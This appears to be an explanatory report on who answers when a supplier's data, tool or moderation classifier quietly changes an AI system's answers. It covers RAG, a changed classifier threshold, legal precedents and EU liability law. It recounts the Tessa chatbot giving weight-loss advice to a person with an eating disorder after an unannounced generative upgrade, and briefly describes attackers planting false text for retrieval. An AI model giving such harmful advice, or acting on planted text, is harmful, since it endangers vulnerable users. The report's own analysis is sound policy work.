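# Accountability when a third-party data source quietly changes an AI system's values-relevant behavior

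## How outside data and services shape an AI system's answers

Many AI systems depend, while they run, on documents and services that other organizations control. The language model that writes the text stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights. The weights stay the same until someone trains or installs a new version, so they contain nothing about last week's events. Organizations that build on a model therefore connect it to outside sources, such as web pages, databases and classifiers that screen the finished text. When one of those sources changes, the system's answers can change even though the model has not. It is then often unclear who is accountable for the result, especially if the subject is contested or dangerous and the change came without notice.

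The deployer is the organization that offers the system to its users. The model developer, which may be the same company, trained the language model inside it. A supplier is a third party whose data or service the system uses while running. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider network of organizations that contribute to one AI product. One of its examples is an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits, with a model from one firm, further training by a second and data from two hospitals. The firms and hospitals make those contributions before release, but a source that the system consults for every question can change the product at any time afterward.

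### One question to a health assistant

Suppose a chain of clinics, the deployer, licenses a model from a developer and uses it to offer patients a health assistant. A pregnant patient with a fever asks whether she can take acetaminophen (paracetamol in Europe) and how much would be too much.

Authorities disagree about the first half of that question. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began changing acetaminophen's label, citing evidence that use in pregnancy may be associated with autism and ADHD in children. The European Union did not change its guidelines and found no evidence that the drug causes autism, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA to tweak Tylenol safety label*. Later research has been reassuring. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports on another study that compared siblings with different exposures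 before birth.

The assistant first looks up documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the collection of documents is the corpus. As *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) explains, the software turns the question and the stored passages into lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, then returns the passages most similar to the question. For this patient it returns a public health agency's page on medicines in pregnancy. On Monday the page describes acetaminophen as the usual choice for a fever, and the assistant reassures the patient. On Tuesday the agency rewrites the page to warn of a possible link with autism. A patient who asks that day gets a warning, because the clinics' instructions require the model to rely on what the software retrieves. Ning (2026),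 in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, produced the same kind of shift by experiment, enlarging the corpus while keeping the requested model, the prompt and the retrieval policy fixed. One question got the answer "The Devastator" both times before the change and "The Executor", a different ship, both times after it.

Next the assistant calls a tool, an outside program that supplies data or carries out an action. Many systems find and call tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Here the tool looks up drug labels, much as the FDA's own public service does. Manufacturers submit the labels, the FDA reformats them, and other people's software can then request particular sections, such as the adverse reactions. The FDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* calls a label a "living document", gives the update frequency as weekly, and states that the agency has neither altered nor verified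 the content. A new value can therefore come from a manufacturer the clinics have never dealt with. Hopkins and colleagues note more generally that people who build one component usually know which others feed directly into it, but may know little about the sources behind those.

A changed default can affect an assistant's answers as much as a changed value. Suppose the clinics' request specifies acetaminophen but no type of product, because the tool has always returned a plain over-the-counter label. The supplier then makes the most recently updated label the default. That label is for a prescription product that combines acetaminophen with an opioid, and the assistant starts passing on its pregnancy warning as if it applied to the plain tablet. Suppliers can also remove functions. The National Library of Medicine, a US government library, discontinued the drug-interaction features of its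 RxNav service on January 2, 2024. From that day, a health assistant programmed to treat a missing reply as "no interactions found" would have told patients this even about drugs that do interact.

The model now writes its answer from the patient's question, the clinics' standing instructions, the retrieved page and the tool's output. The clinics wrote only the instructions. The model's weights, which determine how it turns this input into text, have not changed since last month.

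Before the patient sees the draft, a moderation service checks it. This outside classifier scores text as harmful or acceptable, which determines what the system blocks. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, describes a service that returns an overall flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, including instructions for self-harm. OpenAI advises deployers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Some software still blocks automatically. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI moderation* documents a component that rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a fixed threshold.

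The patient asked how much is too much, so the draft answer mentions a dangerous dose, which a classifier might score as close to self-harm advice. Suppose the draft scores 0.31 and the clinics block at 0.40, so the patient gets the answer. The supplier then installs a new classifier that scores the same text 0.46, and the next patient gets a refusal. The clinics' threshold is still 0.40, but it now blocks different text. The same thing would happen if the supplier moved the cutoff for its own flag.

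Those scores are invented, but the mechanism is real. When OpenAI last replaced its classifier, Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new scores represented the probability of a violation more accurately, which implies that the same number had meant something different before. Kivlichan also promised more consistency across later versions, but OpenAI still warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Such upgrades may be infrequent, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a version from September 2024 that was still in service in June 2026. A deployer can guard against surprise with a version pin, which requests a dated version by name instead of the latest one.

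### What counts as a quiet change

Values-relevant behavior is what a system says, refuses or does on matters that are morally or politically contested or relevant to safety. A quiet change is one that a supplier makes without giving the deployer or users effective notice. The accountability problem arises when a quiet change alters values-relevant behavior.

The agency's rewritten page on acetaminophen counts as a quiet, values-relevant change if the agency told nobody about it. If the agency instead corrected its press office's telephone number without notice, the assistant would give out a different number, but nothing contested or dangerous would depend on it. The FDA's move against acetaminophen did concern a contested question of safety, but it wasn't quiet, because the FDA announced it and wrote to physicians nationwide. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks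 Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight*, the proposal must also stay open to public comment for at least 45 days for over-the-counter products.

"Effective" is the difficult word in the definition. A deployer who reads OpenAI's standing warning about recalibration has reason to expect some change eventually, but can't tell from it when the change will come or what kind of text will start to fail.

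US government datasets have changed on a contested matter, mostly without notice. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, found that on March 5, 2025, someone renamed a column from "gender" to "sex" in a Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on health-care use. Nobody had modified the dataset since its publication in 2022, and on May 1 its change log was still empty. Of the 232 datasets in their study, 114 had been substantially altered. The alterations included the same switch of words in 106 of those, and only 15 of the 114 indicated any change, according to the passage in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data. Euronews (2025) reported that the agencies had neither confirmed nor explained the changes, and that it was unclear whether the underlying numbers had changed or only the labels. The difference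 matters because some people answer a survey differently depending on which word it uses.

This evidence concerns datasets and does not show that any AI system's answers changed. But the altered files included figures on stroke deaths, and a health assistant that used them could have picked up the new terms with no log entry to alert its deployer.

Neglect is harder to fit under the definition of a quiet change. Klonick and DiResta (2026) report in *Invisible Source Skew* that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia run by the company xAI, appears not to have updated any article since April 24, 2026. xAI made no announcement, and more than 13,000 user corrections sat in a queue. Independent analysts have estimated that Grokipedia links appeared in roughly 356,000 citations across AI systems. A deployer who compared today's pages with yesterday's would find no difference, but it still makes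 sense to count this as a quiet change because the supplier stopped maintaining a source that others relied on it to maintain.

### Other reasons an answer can change

The patient may get a different answer from last week's because the agency rewrote its page. The answer may also differ because the clinics replaced that page with a European regulator's, the developer updated the model, or an attacker planted false text where the retrieval software would find it. This report covers only the first case, in which a supplier changes its own content. Anyone who blames a supplier has to rule out the other three causes.

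Outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether a third party or the deployer caused a change in an AI system's answers. Klonick and DiResta describe a drop in how often ChatGPT cited Reddit, the discussion site. According to the analytics company Promptwatch, Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers averaged 3.83 percent from July 18 to August 7, 2026, and 0.52 percent from August 14 to 17. The decline began on the day that ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches. OpenAI, the deployer, appears to have changed its selection of sources, though nobody outside the company knows for certain. Reddit's share had also fallen in September 2025, from roughly 10 percent to around 2 percent. Some analysts blamed Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. The analytics firm Semrush doubted that this could account for the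 size of the drop and suggested that OpenAI might also have rebalanced its sources. Outsiders could not determine whether Google, OpenAI or both were responsible.

To a patient, a model update can look the same as a change in the documents. Hopkins and colleagues note that changing a model can break the products built on it or make them behave unexpectedly, and that downstream firms may be unable to reverse the effect. The clinics' answer on acetaminophen could change on the day of an update even if every document stayed the same.

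Attackers exploit the same dependence on outside text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that systems often treat retrieved content as evidence even when it is stale or hostile. On a site where anyone can post, an attacker may use the same editing box as an ordinary contributor and differ only in intent.

### Contracted suppliers and open publishers

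A contracted supplier has an agreement with the deployer, or terms of service that the deployer accepted. Reddit is a contracted supplier to OpenAI and Google through licensing deals reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each. An open publisher has no agreement with the deployer. The agency in the example put its page on the web for the public, and the clinics' software reads it, but the agency may not know that the assistant exists.

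Public bodies may publish data openly or supply it under written conditions. The National Library of Medicine does both, with web pages that anyone can read and drug-data services governed by its *Terms of Service*. Developers may use most of these services for free but may send no more than 20 requests per second, and the library asks them to display a statement that it "is not responsible for the product". These conditions mostly restrict the deployer. A contract can include a duty to give notice of changes, but the two sides may not have included one. The library also offers a version that deployers can install on their own machines. A deployer that works from a snapshot, a stored copy of a source at a known time, decides for itself when to take in new data.

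### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

If the agency had not rewritten its page, the patient would have received the old answer, so in that sense the agency caused the change. The clinics also caused it by choosing to retrieve the page, as did the developer by training the model to follow retrieved text. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many contributors.

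The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share: the person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, the person must be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and the person must be free to act otherwise. An agency whose data change alters an assistant's answers meets the first condition, but may well fail the second if it has never heard of the assistant.

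Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Much later work adopts this definition. Publishing a list of their sources makes the clinics transparent, but they become accountable only when a forum such as a health regulator can demand to know why the advice changed and penalize a bad answer. The accountable actor need not be the one who did the harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that a society may designate someone as accountable because of their position in an organization, their money or their ability to give an explanation.

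Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and strict liability can impose it on a party that did nothing wrong. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) applies this idea to ethics. When many individually harmless actions combine to cause a bad outcome, Floridi would by default assign full moral responsibility to every agent that causally contributed, whatever its intentions. In the example, the agency, the clinics and the developer would all be responsible. This gives each of them a reason to be careful, but it may be less useful to a patient who wants one organization to explain the advice.

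The dispute over quiet changes to data sources is mainly about who is accountable, in Bovens's sense. One view is that the deployer should answer for any shift in its system's behavior, because it chose the sources and offered the system to users. Another is that the supplier should be accountable, because it made the change and was best placed to announce it. A third is that accountability should be divided along the supply chain, with each organization answering for what it could foresee and control.

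## The case for holding the deployer accountable

The patient who asked about acetaminophen knows only one organization in the chain, her clinic, whose name is on the assistant. If the advice changes overnight, she will call the clinic, because she has never heard of the company behind the drug-label tool and has no practical way to question it.

People who would hold the deployer accountable start from her position and then look at what the clinics could have done. The clinics chose every source the assistant uses and could have chosen others. They profit from the assistant, or at least save staff time with it. They can read each answer next to the page and tool output that shaped it, whereas the agency never sees an answer. They can also test the assistant's answers before patients use it, and disconnect an unreliable supplier the same day.

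The clinics can be accountable without being the only cause of the change. An organization that builds a product from other people's parts and offers it under its own name vouches for the whole product. Similarly, a restaurant that serves bad oysters is responsible to the diner, even though it may have a claim against its wholesaler.

The deployer's defense is that it could not have foreseen the agency's edit. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reject a similar defense for AI agents that act in ways their deployers did not intend. They argue that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The same reasoning applies to the agency's edit, because anyone who builds on web pages knows that they change, even if the clinics couldn't have predicted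 this particular edit. The FDA and OpenAI tell users of their services to expect changes.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic version of this argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that accident law, as long as it stays just, should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the least expense, whether or not they did anything wrong. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm.

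Suppose, using invented figures, that quiet changes to the agency's page would do $60,000 of harm a year to the clinics' patients through the health assistant. The clinics could prevent nearly all of it for $10,000 by storing an approved copy of the page and paying a pharmacist to read each new version before the assistant uses it. The agency could prevent it for $40,000 by finding out whose software reads its pages and warning all of those operators about changes. Patients could prevent it by checking every answer with a doctor, which would cost $200,000 in fees and lost time. If the clinics have to pay for the harm, they will spend $10,000 to avoid it. If the agency has to pay, it will spend four times as much for the same result, or take the page down. If the patients bear the harm, nobody will prevent it, because checking would cost them more than the harm does.

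Courts rarely have such figures. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi proposed that they ask an easier question, namely which side is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the answer. The clinics know how many pregnant patients use the assistant and can guess what they do with its advice, while the agency has no such information. To allow for mistakes, Calabresi also argued that when it is unclear who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay someone else to take precautions. The clinics already have a contract with the supplier of the drug-label tool and could try to buy advance notice from it, which a patient could not do.

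The figures above are for only one deployer. If a thousand deployers read the same page and each spends $10,000 on a pharmacist, together they spend $10 million on a problem that the agency could have dealt with for $40,000. Deployers would still bear part of their cost if the agency acted, because a warning prevents nothing until somebody at the clinic reads it and acts, but that probably doesn't close a gap of this size. The case for holding the deployer accountable under Calabresi's test is clearest when the danger lies in a particular use, such as dosage advice for pregnant women, and least clear when one change by a popular supplier affects everyone in the same way.

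### An airline's chatbot and a pilot's chart

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already traveled. Another page of the website ruled this out, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

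Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

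This helps the patient, who has no more reason than Moffatt did to know which of the assistant's inputs are reliable. But the case involved no third-party source that we know of: the page that contradicted the chatbot was Air Canada's own, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. The clinics could answer that they had checked the agency's page a month earlier and had no notice of the edit. The decision is also a small-claims ruling, which does not bind other courts.

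An older American case is closer, because the faulty data came from outside the company held liable. On September 8, 1973, a cargo plane flew into Mount Dutton, near Cold Bay in Alaska, killing all six people aboard. The crew had been using a chart from Jeppesen, a private publisher that sold charts to pilots. Jeppesen had drawn the chart from a table of courses and altitudes in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its procedure for landing by instruments. A jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985).

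*Spatial Products* (2008), a case summary that quotes the opinion at length, reports that the court treated the chart as a product and applied strict liability, even assuming that every defect in the chart came from the government's failure to establish a safe procedure. Jeppesen argued that it had accurately republished a government regulation. The court replied that Jeppesen had also converted the text into graphic form and represented that the chart contained all the necessary information. Under Jeppesen's own manual, employees were also supposed to research each procedure, so the company could have detected the error and asked for a correction.

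Much of this applies to the clinics. Their assistant also turns a public agency's text into something new, and patients assume the result is complete. A deployer can't easily claim that a source was beyond its control if it is able to check that source.

*Brocklesby* is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Jeppesen was not clearly an innocent republisher. In *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, the company later tried to recover its money from the government under an agreement the two had made before the trial. An FAA specialist had originally included a curved approach path with a minimum altitude of 8,000 feet, well above the mountain, but a superior deleted it before publication. Jeppesen had left off the chart a government warning about where the airport's navigation signal was unusable, and its president testified that the company had not checked the procedure against those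 restrictions. The Claims Court concluded that the jury had found both omissions to be causes of the crash, and noted that correcting either would have prevented it. *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers* (Obloy and Sharetts-Sullivan) describes Jeppesen as not negligent, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

Congress also passed a law in December 1985, now in *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code, under which the government must agree to reimburse a chart publisher for claims arising from a defective flight procedure if the FAA prescribed the procedure, the publisher depicted it accurately, and the defect was not obvious. Obloy and Sharetts-Sullivan, who worked at the US Defense Mapping Agency, attribute the law to the impact of *Brocklesby* on Jeppesen. The current regulation, *§ 15.101 Applicability* in the eCFR, extends the protection to data on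 cockpit displays. A crash victim's family can still sue the publisher, and the agency that made the mistake covers the cost. People who would hold the deployer accountable can accept this arrangement, since they mostly care about who answers to the victim first. But the clinics have no similar statute to reimburse them.

The Ninth Circuit limited the reach of *Brocklesby* in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to pick and eat. The court refused to apply strict liability to the publisher. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, which is a technical tool, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass, which is "pure thought and expression". The judges added that software that fails to produce the result for which it was designed might belong with the compass. On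 that reasoning, an assistant is something like a compass when it reports a maximum dose and more like the book when it summarizes the dispute over autism, so strict liability of the *Brocklesby* kind would be least available for the contested answers.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is about to impose a broader form of strict liability on many deployers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products. As Inside Privacy explains, manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault.

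The patient must first show that the assistant is a product. The 1985 rules left this unclear for software, but Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) confirms that the new definition includes software and AI systems. The software can run on the patient's phone or in a data center. The clinics count as the manufacturer if they developed the assistant or put their own name on it. If they merely deploy another company's finished assistant under that company's name, the directive may not cover them, because it places liability mainly on manufacturers.

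She must also show that the assistant was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. An answer can be wrong or politically slanted without being unsafe in this sense.

The directive defines a "related service" as a digital service connected to a product in such a way that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. One example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Such a service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that consents to a third party supplying or updating a component has control over that component, even if the manufacturer never sees the update, but merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent.

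The definition of control matters because it can decide whether a manufacturer may use a long-standing defense. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, as it always does when a quiet change causes it. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, a legal summary, the defense fails if the defect comes from a related service, a software update, a missing update or a substantial modification, so long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

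The maker of a defective component can also be liable. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), already listed providers of related services among the businesses that might have to pay. The patient may claim the full amount from any liable business, and the clinics can't reduce what they owe her by pointing to a third party's contribution. The clinics can try to recover the money from the supplier afterward, but if the supplier is a small software company, they may have waived that right in the contract.

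### Does a changed source fall within the directive?

The drug-label tool is the easiest case. The assistant can't look up a dose without it, and the clinics connected it themselves, so it is probably a related service within their control, like the traffic feed. If a new default leads the assistant to report the wrong product's dosage and a patient is injured, the clinics can't defend themselves by arguing that the tool changed after launch. The moderation service probably qualifies too, if it must score each answer before the assistant sends it. But a patient who received a refusal would have to prove that the refusal injured her.

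The agency's page is probably not a component, and the agency is probably not liable for it. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages at its beginning, information is not a product, and product liability does not extend to the content of digital files. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021 in a case about a newspaper whose health tip injured a reader.

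The clinics are in a different position because their product is the assistant, not the page. They would argue that the assistant was safe at launch and that only some information changed. The patient's best reply is that the assistant was defective from the start, since the clinics built it to pass on even dangerous edits without checking them. She could add that the clinics' software copied the new page into the corpus, which looks much like an update. The clinics might answer that the assistant's advice is also only information. This seems weak when the software's whole function is to give advice, but the directive doesn't settle the question and no court has yet applied the new rules.

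Even a patient who wins on all of this can recover only for death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. The recitals exclude purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination as grounds for liability on their own, though other laws may cover them.

The directive leaves out most of the harms that make a quiet change values-relevant. A patient has no claim if the agency's new warning frightens her for a week without making her ill, though she might have one if she avoids acetaminophen because of the warning and an untreated high fever injures her. If the assistant switches from "gender" to "sex" because someone renamed a column, or stops discussing abortion because a classifier's scores moved, people who object have not suffered the required kind of damage.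 Moffatt's lost fare would not qualify either. The directive therefore gives deployers a strong reason to watch their sources for changes that could injure someone, but very little reason to watch for changes of political or moral slant.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date that comes from a correction to the original text (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). An assistant that the clinics launched in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules, at least until they modify it substantially. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, but in June only about a third of them had published draft bills (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). If a state is late, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

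### How bank regulators treat outside suppliers

In banking, a form of deployer accountability applies before anyone is harmed. In June 2023 the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. Its central principle is that a bank that outsources an activity remains as responsible for it as if the bank had done the work itself. The guidance covers planning, choosing a supplier, the contract, continuing oversight and termination. The contract terms it suggests include notice of significant changes at the supplier.

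Suppose a bank's chatbot answers questions about rejected mortgage applications, and an outside moderation service begins to block any message that mentions race. Customers who ask whether they were rejected because of their race now get a refusal. A regulator's examiner can ask the bank how this happened and why nobody noticed, and can criticize its oversight of the vendor. The bank could explain that the vendor changed its classifier, but that would not excuse the bank. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with the regulator as the forum to which the bank must explain itself. Nobody has to prove damage first.

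The guidance does not have the force of law, although examiners can act on unsafe practices and legal violations they find. It also concerns business arrangements, and a public web page that the chatbot merely reads is hard to describe as one. The bank's duties toward the page's publisher are therefore less clear than its duties toward a contracted supplier.

### The small deployer

A large bank can send a team to inspect a supplier, but a clinic with two doctors and a part-time computer technician can't. If the clinic asked OpenAI for sixty days' notice of a new classifier, it wouldn't get it. Holding such a clinic accountable for the classifier seems to punish it for being small.

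Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give reasons to think that this problem goes beyond bargaining power. Companies further up the supply chain may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not realize they have created one. Some risks come from how components interact and appear only once the system is in use. They argue that putting the whole burden on one organization makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would still hold the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would add duties for others.

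Defenders of the deployer view reply that the small clinic has more choices than the objection allows. It can have the assistant book appointments and explain opening hours but send every question about medicines in pregnancy to a pharmacist. It can keep a snapshot of the agency's page and update it only after a doctor has read the new version. It can also decline a supplier that offers neither notice of changes nor a way to stay on a fixed version. Similarly, under the bank guidance, a bank that lacks the bargaining power to get the terms it wants should decide whether it can accept the remaining risk and, if it can't, look elsewhere or do the work itself.

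These choices have drawbacks. A snapshot protects patients from a bad edit but also delays a good one, so a clinic that is slow to update may keep giving advice that the agency has withdrawn for sound reasons. A snapshot does not help with a classifier that runs on the supplier's computers, and a version pin works there only for as long as the supplier keeps the old version running. A small clinic that wants to decline the supplier may find that the alternatives come with the same terms, leaving it to accept them or go without an assistant. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter the use of AI agents if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

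Calabresi's argument can answer part of this objection. If an assistant would not be worth running once the clinic paid for the harm it does, then on his account the clinic should not run it, however small its budget. This reply is convincing for dosage advice, where a mistake can kill and a pharmacist can be reached by phone. It is less convincing for a low-risk assistant that many people find useful, because patients would lose a service over a change that the supplier could have announced in one email.

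## The case for holding the supplier accountable

The supplier of the clinics' moderation service knows when it will install a new classifier. It has both versions and has probably compared them on the same text. The clinics know none of this and may find out only when a patient complains about a refusal. People who would hold the supplier accountable start from this difference in knowledge. A deployer can watch for changes, but it has to monitor every source constantly because it doesn't know when or where the next one will happen.

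A warning also costs less when it comes from one place. In the invented figures used earlier, the agency spends $40,000 a year to warn everyone, while each deployer working alone spends $10,000. If a deployer who gets the warning still spends $2,000 on reading it and checking its own assistant, the two arrangements cost the same with five deployers. With a thousand, the agency's warning saves almost $8 million.

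Without a duty, a supplier often has little reason to send the notice. It would do the work of warning while deployers and their patients got the benefit, and an announcement might suggest that the old version was faulty. Some paid services have more reason to help customers manage changes. OpenAI already lets customers request a dated version of its classifier, presumably because people with software to maintain want one. But a deployer often can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one until the first silent change, so care may not win many customers. An agency that publishes for free gains nothing from deployers whether it is careful or not.

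Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about the change either. When a manufacturer revises a drug label, the company behind the clinics' tool may pass on the new text without noticing. A duty of notice could reasonably cover only what that company knew or could easily have checked.

### What the duty would contain

Medical device makers have long worked under a similar arrangement. A US regulation, quoted in its January 2025 wording in FindLaw's *Purchasing controls*, required manufacturers to obtain, "where possible", an agreement that suppliers would notify them of changes to a product or service, so that the manufacturer could determine whether the change might affect the quality of the finished device. The clinics need much the same division of work, in which the supplier describes the change and the clinics, who know their patients, judge whether it matters. But the regulation was weak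 because it placed a duty only on the manufacturer, so a supplier could refuse the agreement.

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for that system must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the third party will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that companies relying on outside inputs need this help to comply with the rest of the Act. The Article 25 paragraph on these agreements doesn't mention notice of changes, so an agreement could leave it vague.

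A fuller duty would begin with the supplier attaching a version number to every reply from a tool or classifier, which takes little work. The clinics' software would alert a pharmacist whenever the number differed from the previous day's. These alerts would reveal the new classifier that scores the same draft 0.46 instead of 0.31, and also the changed default in the drug-label tool, provided that the supplier counts a new default as a new version. But the clinics couldn't tell from the number what had changed, and they would receive it only once the change had taken effect, so the first few patients may still get the altered answer.

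Advance notice would reach the clinics earlier, but the supplier would have to accept some delay and keep a list of customers. It suits planned changes, such as a new classifier or the end of a function, but works badly for urgent repairs. If a moderation service discovers a trick for getting self-harm instructions past its filter, it shouldn't announce the repair two weeks ahead, because that would tell people that the trick still works.

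A change log is a dated list of what the supplier altered, and somebody has to write an entry for every release. It helps most when the clinics are trying to work out why an answer changed in March. It can also reveal small data edits that would never get a new version number, such as the renamed column in the Veterans Affairs dataset, but only if the publisher records them.

An overlap period, in which the old version keeps running beside the new one, is probably the most expensive item. The supplier of a classifier would have to pay for the computers and staff to run both. The clinics could then send a few hundred old drafts to each version, find the ones that only the new version blocks, and adjust their threshold before switching. A log entry can't replace this test, because the supplier has never seen the clinics' drafts. The overlap costs almost nothing for a web page, since the agency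 can leave the old text at a dated address, marked as superseded.

The supplier would also need someone who reads reports of harm and has to reply. Complaints can uncover accidental changes by the supplier, as well as neglect, which produces no new version and nothing to log. The salary is a burden for a small publisher, and a channel that nobody reads is useless, as the 13,000 corrections waiting at Grokipedia suggest.

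### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and its software supplier, Cass, disagreed publicly about whether Cass had told NEDA of a change to Tessa, the chatbot on NEDA's website. Researchers at several universities had built Tessa to follow a decision tree and give only prewritten answers. They tested it in a clinical trial and considered it effective when they checked on users six months later. Cass, a San Francisco company, ran the software, and NEDA paid nothing for the service, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

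NEDA began offering the chatbot Tessa in February 2022. Later that year Cass added generative AI, which composes new sentences, to its chatbots, including Tessa. Over the Memorial Day weekend of 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots, as Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports.

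Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told NPR that the new feature came with a "systems upgrade" and that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Rauws also told The Wall Street Journal that Cass had kept to the contract, used data only from authoritative sources and included disclaimers with the generated answers. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, wrote to NPR that the charity was "never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them.

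Both accounts could be true. A contract can let a supplier upgrade its software without requiring it to tell the customer, and neither report quotes the relevant clause. If this contract allowed that, Cass kept its promises even though NEDA ended up offering vulnerable people software the researchers had never tested.

NEDA seems to have believed that nothing had changed, and Cass could have corrected that belief with one email. In 2023, after the upgrade, a NEDA spokesperson told Motherboard that Tessa was "a rule-based, guided conversation", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Thompson told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*) that NEDA had seen nothing like the weight-loss advice among 5,289 users of what was meant to be a "closed product".

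The charity had some warning, though. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged the head of another eating-disorder organization to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said this text was prewritten, but one of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson didn't know what event he meant.

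Maxwell found the problem in a single conversation, so NEDA could have found it with very little testing. But a charity that believes its chatbot can give only approved answers has no obvious reason to keep testing it, and notice of the change would have given it one. Tessa is also an easier case than most, because Cass ran the whole chatbot and knew what kind of people used it. A company that supplies one score or one table to thousands of deployers can't foresee their objections nearly as well.

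### Publishers that promised nothing

The agency that rewrote its page on acetaminophen has no contract with the clinics and can't warn deployers individually unless it finds out who they are. It could more easily warn the public. The Paperwork Reduction Act already requires US federal agencies to give "adequate notice" when they begin, substantially modify or end "significant information dissemination products".

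Doctors sued over this duty in 2025. At the end of January, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA had removed many health pages and datasets without notice to comply with an executive order against "gender ideology". Some of the pages gave guidance on contraception and HIV. Stephanie Liou, a physician in Chicago, told the court that she had lost material she needed to deal with a chlamydia outbreak at a high school. In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the agencies to restore the pages while the case continued. He found that the CDC and its parent department had likely broken the notice requirement, because the pages were important and the agencies had given no warning.

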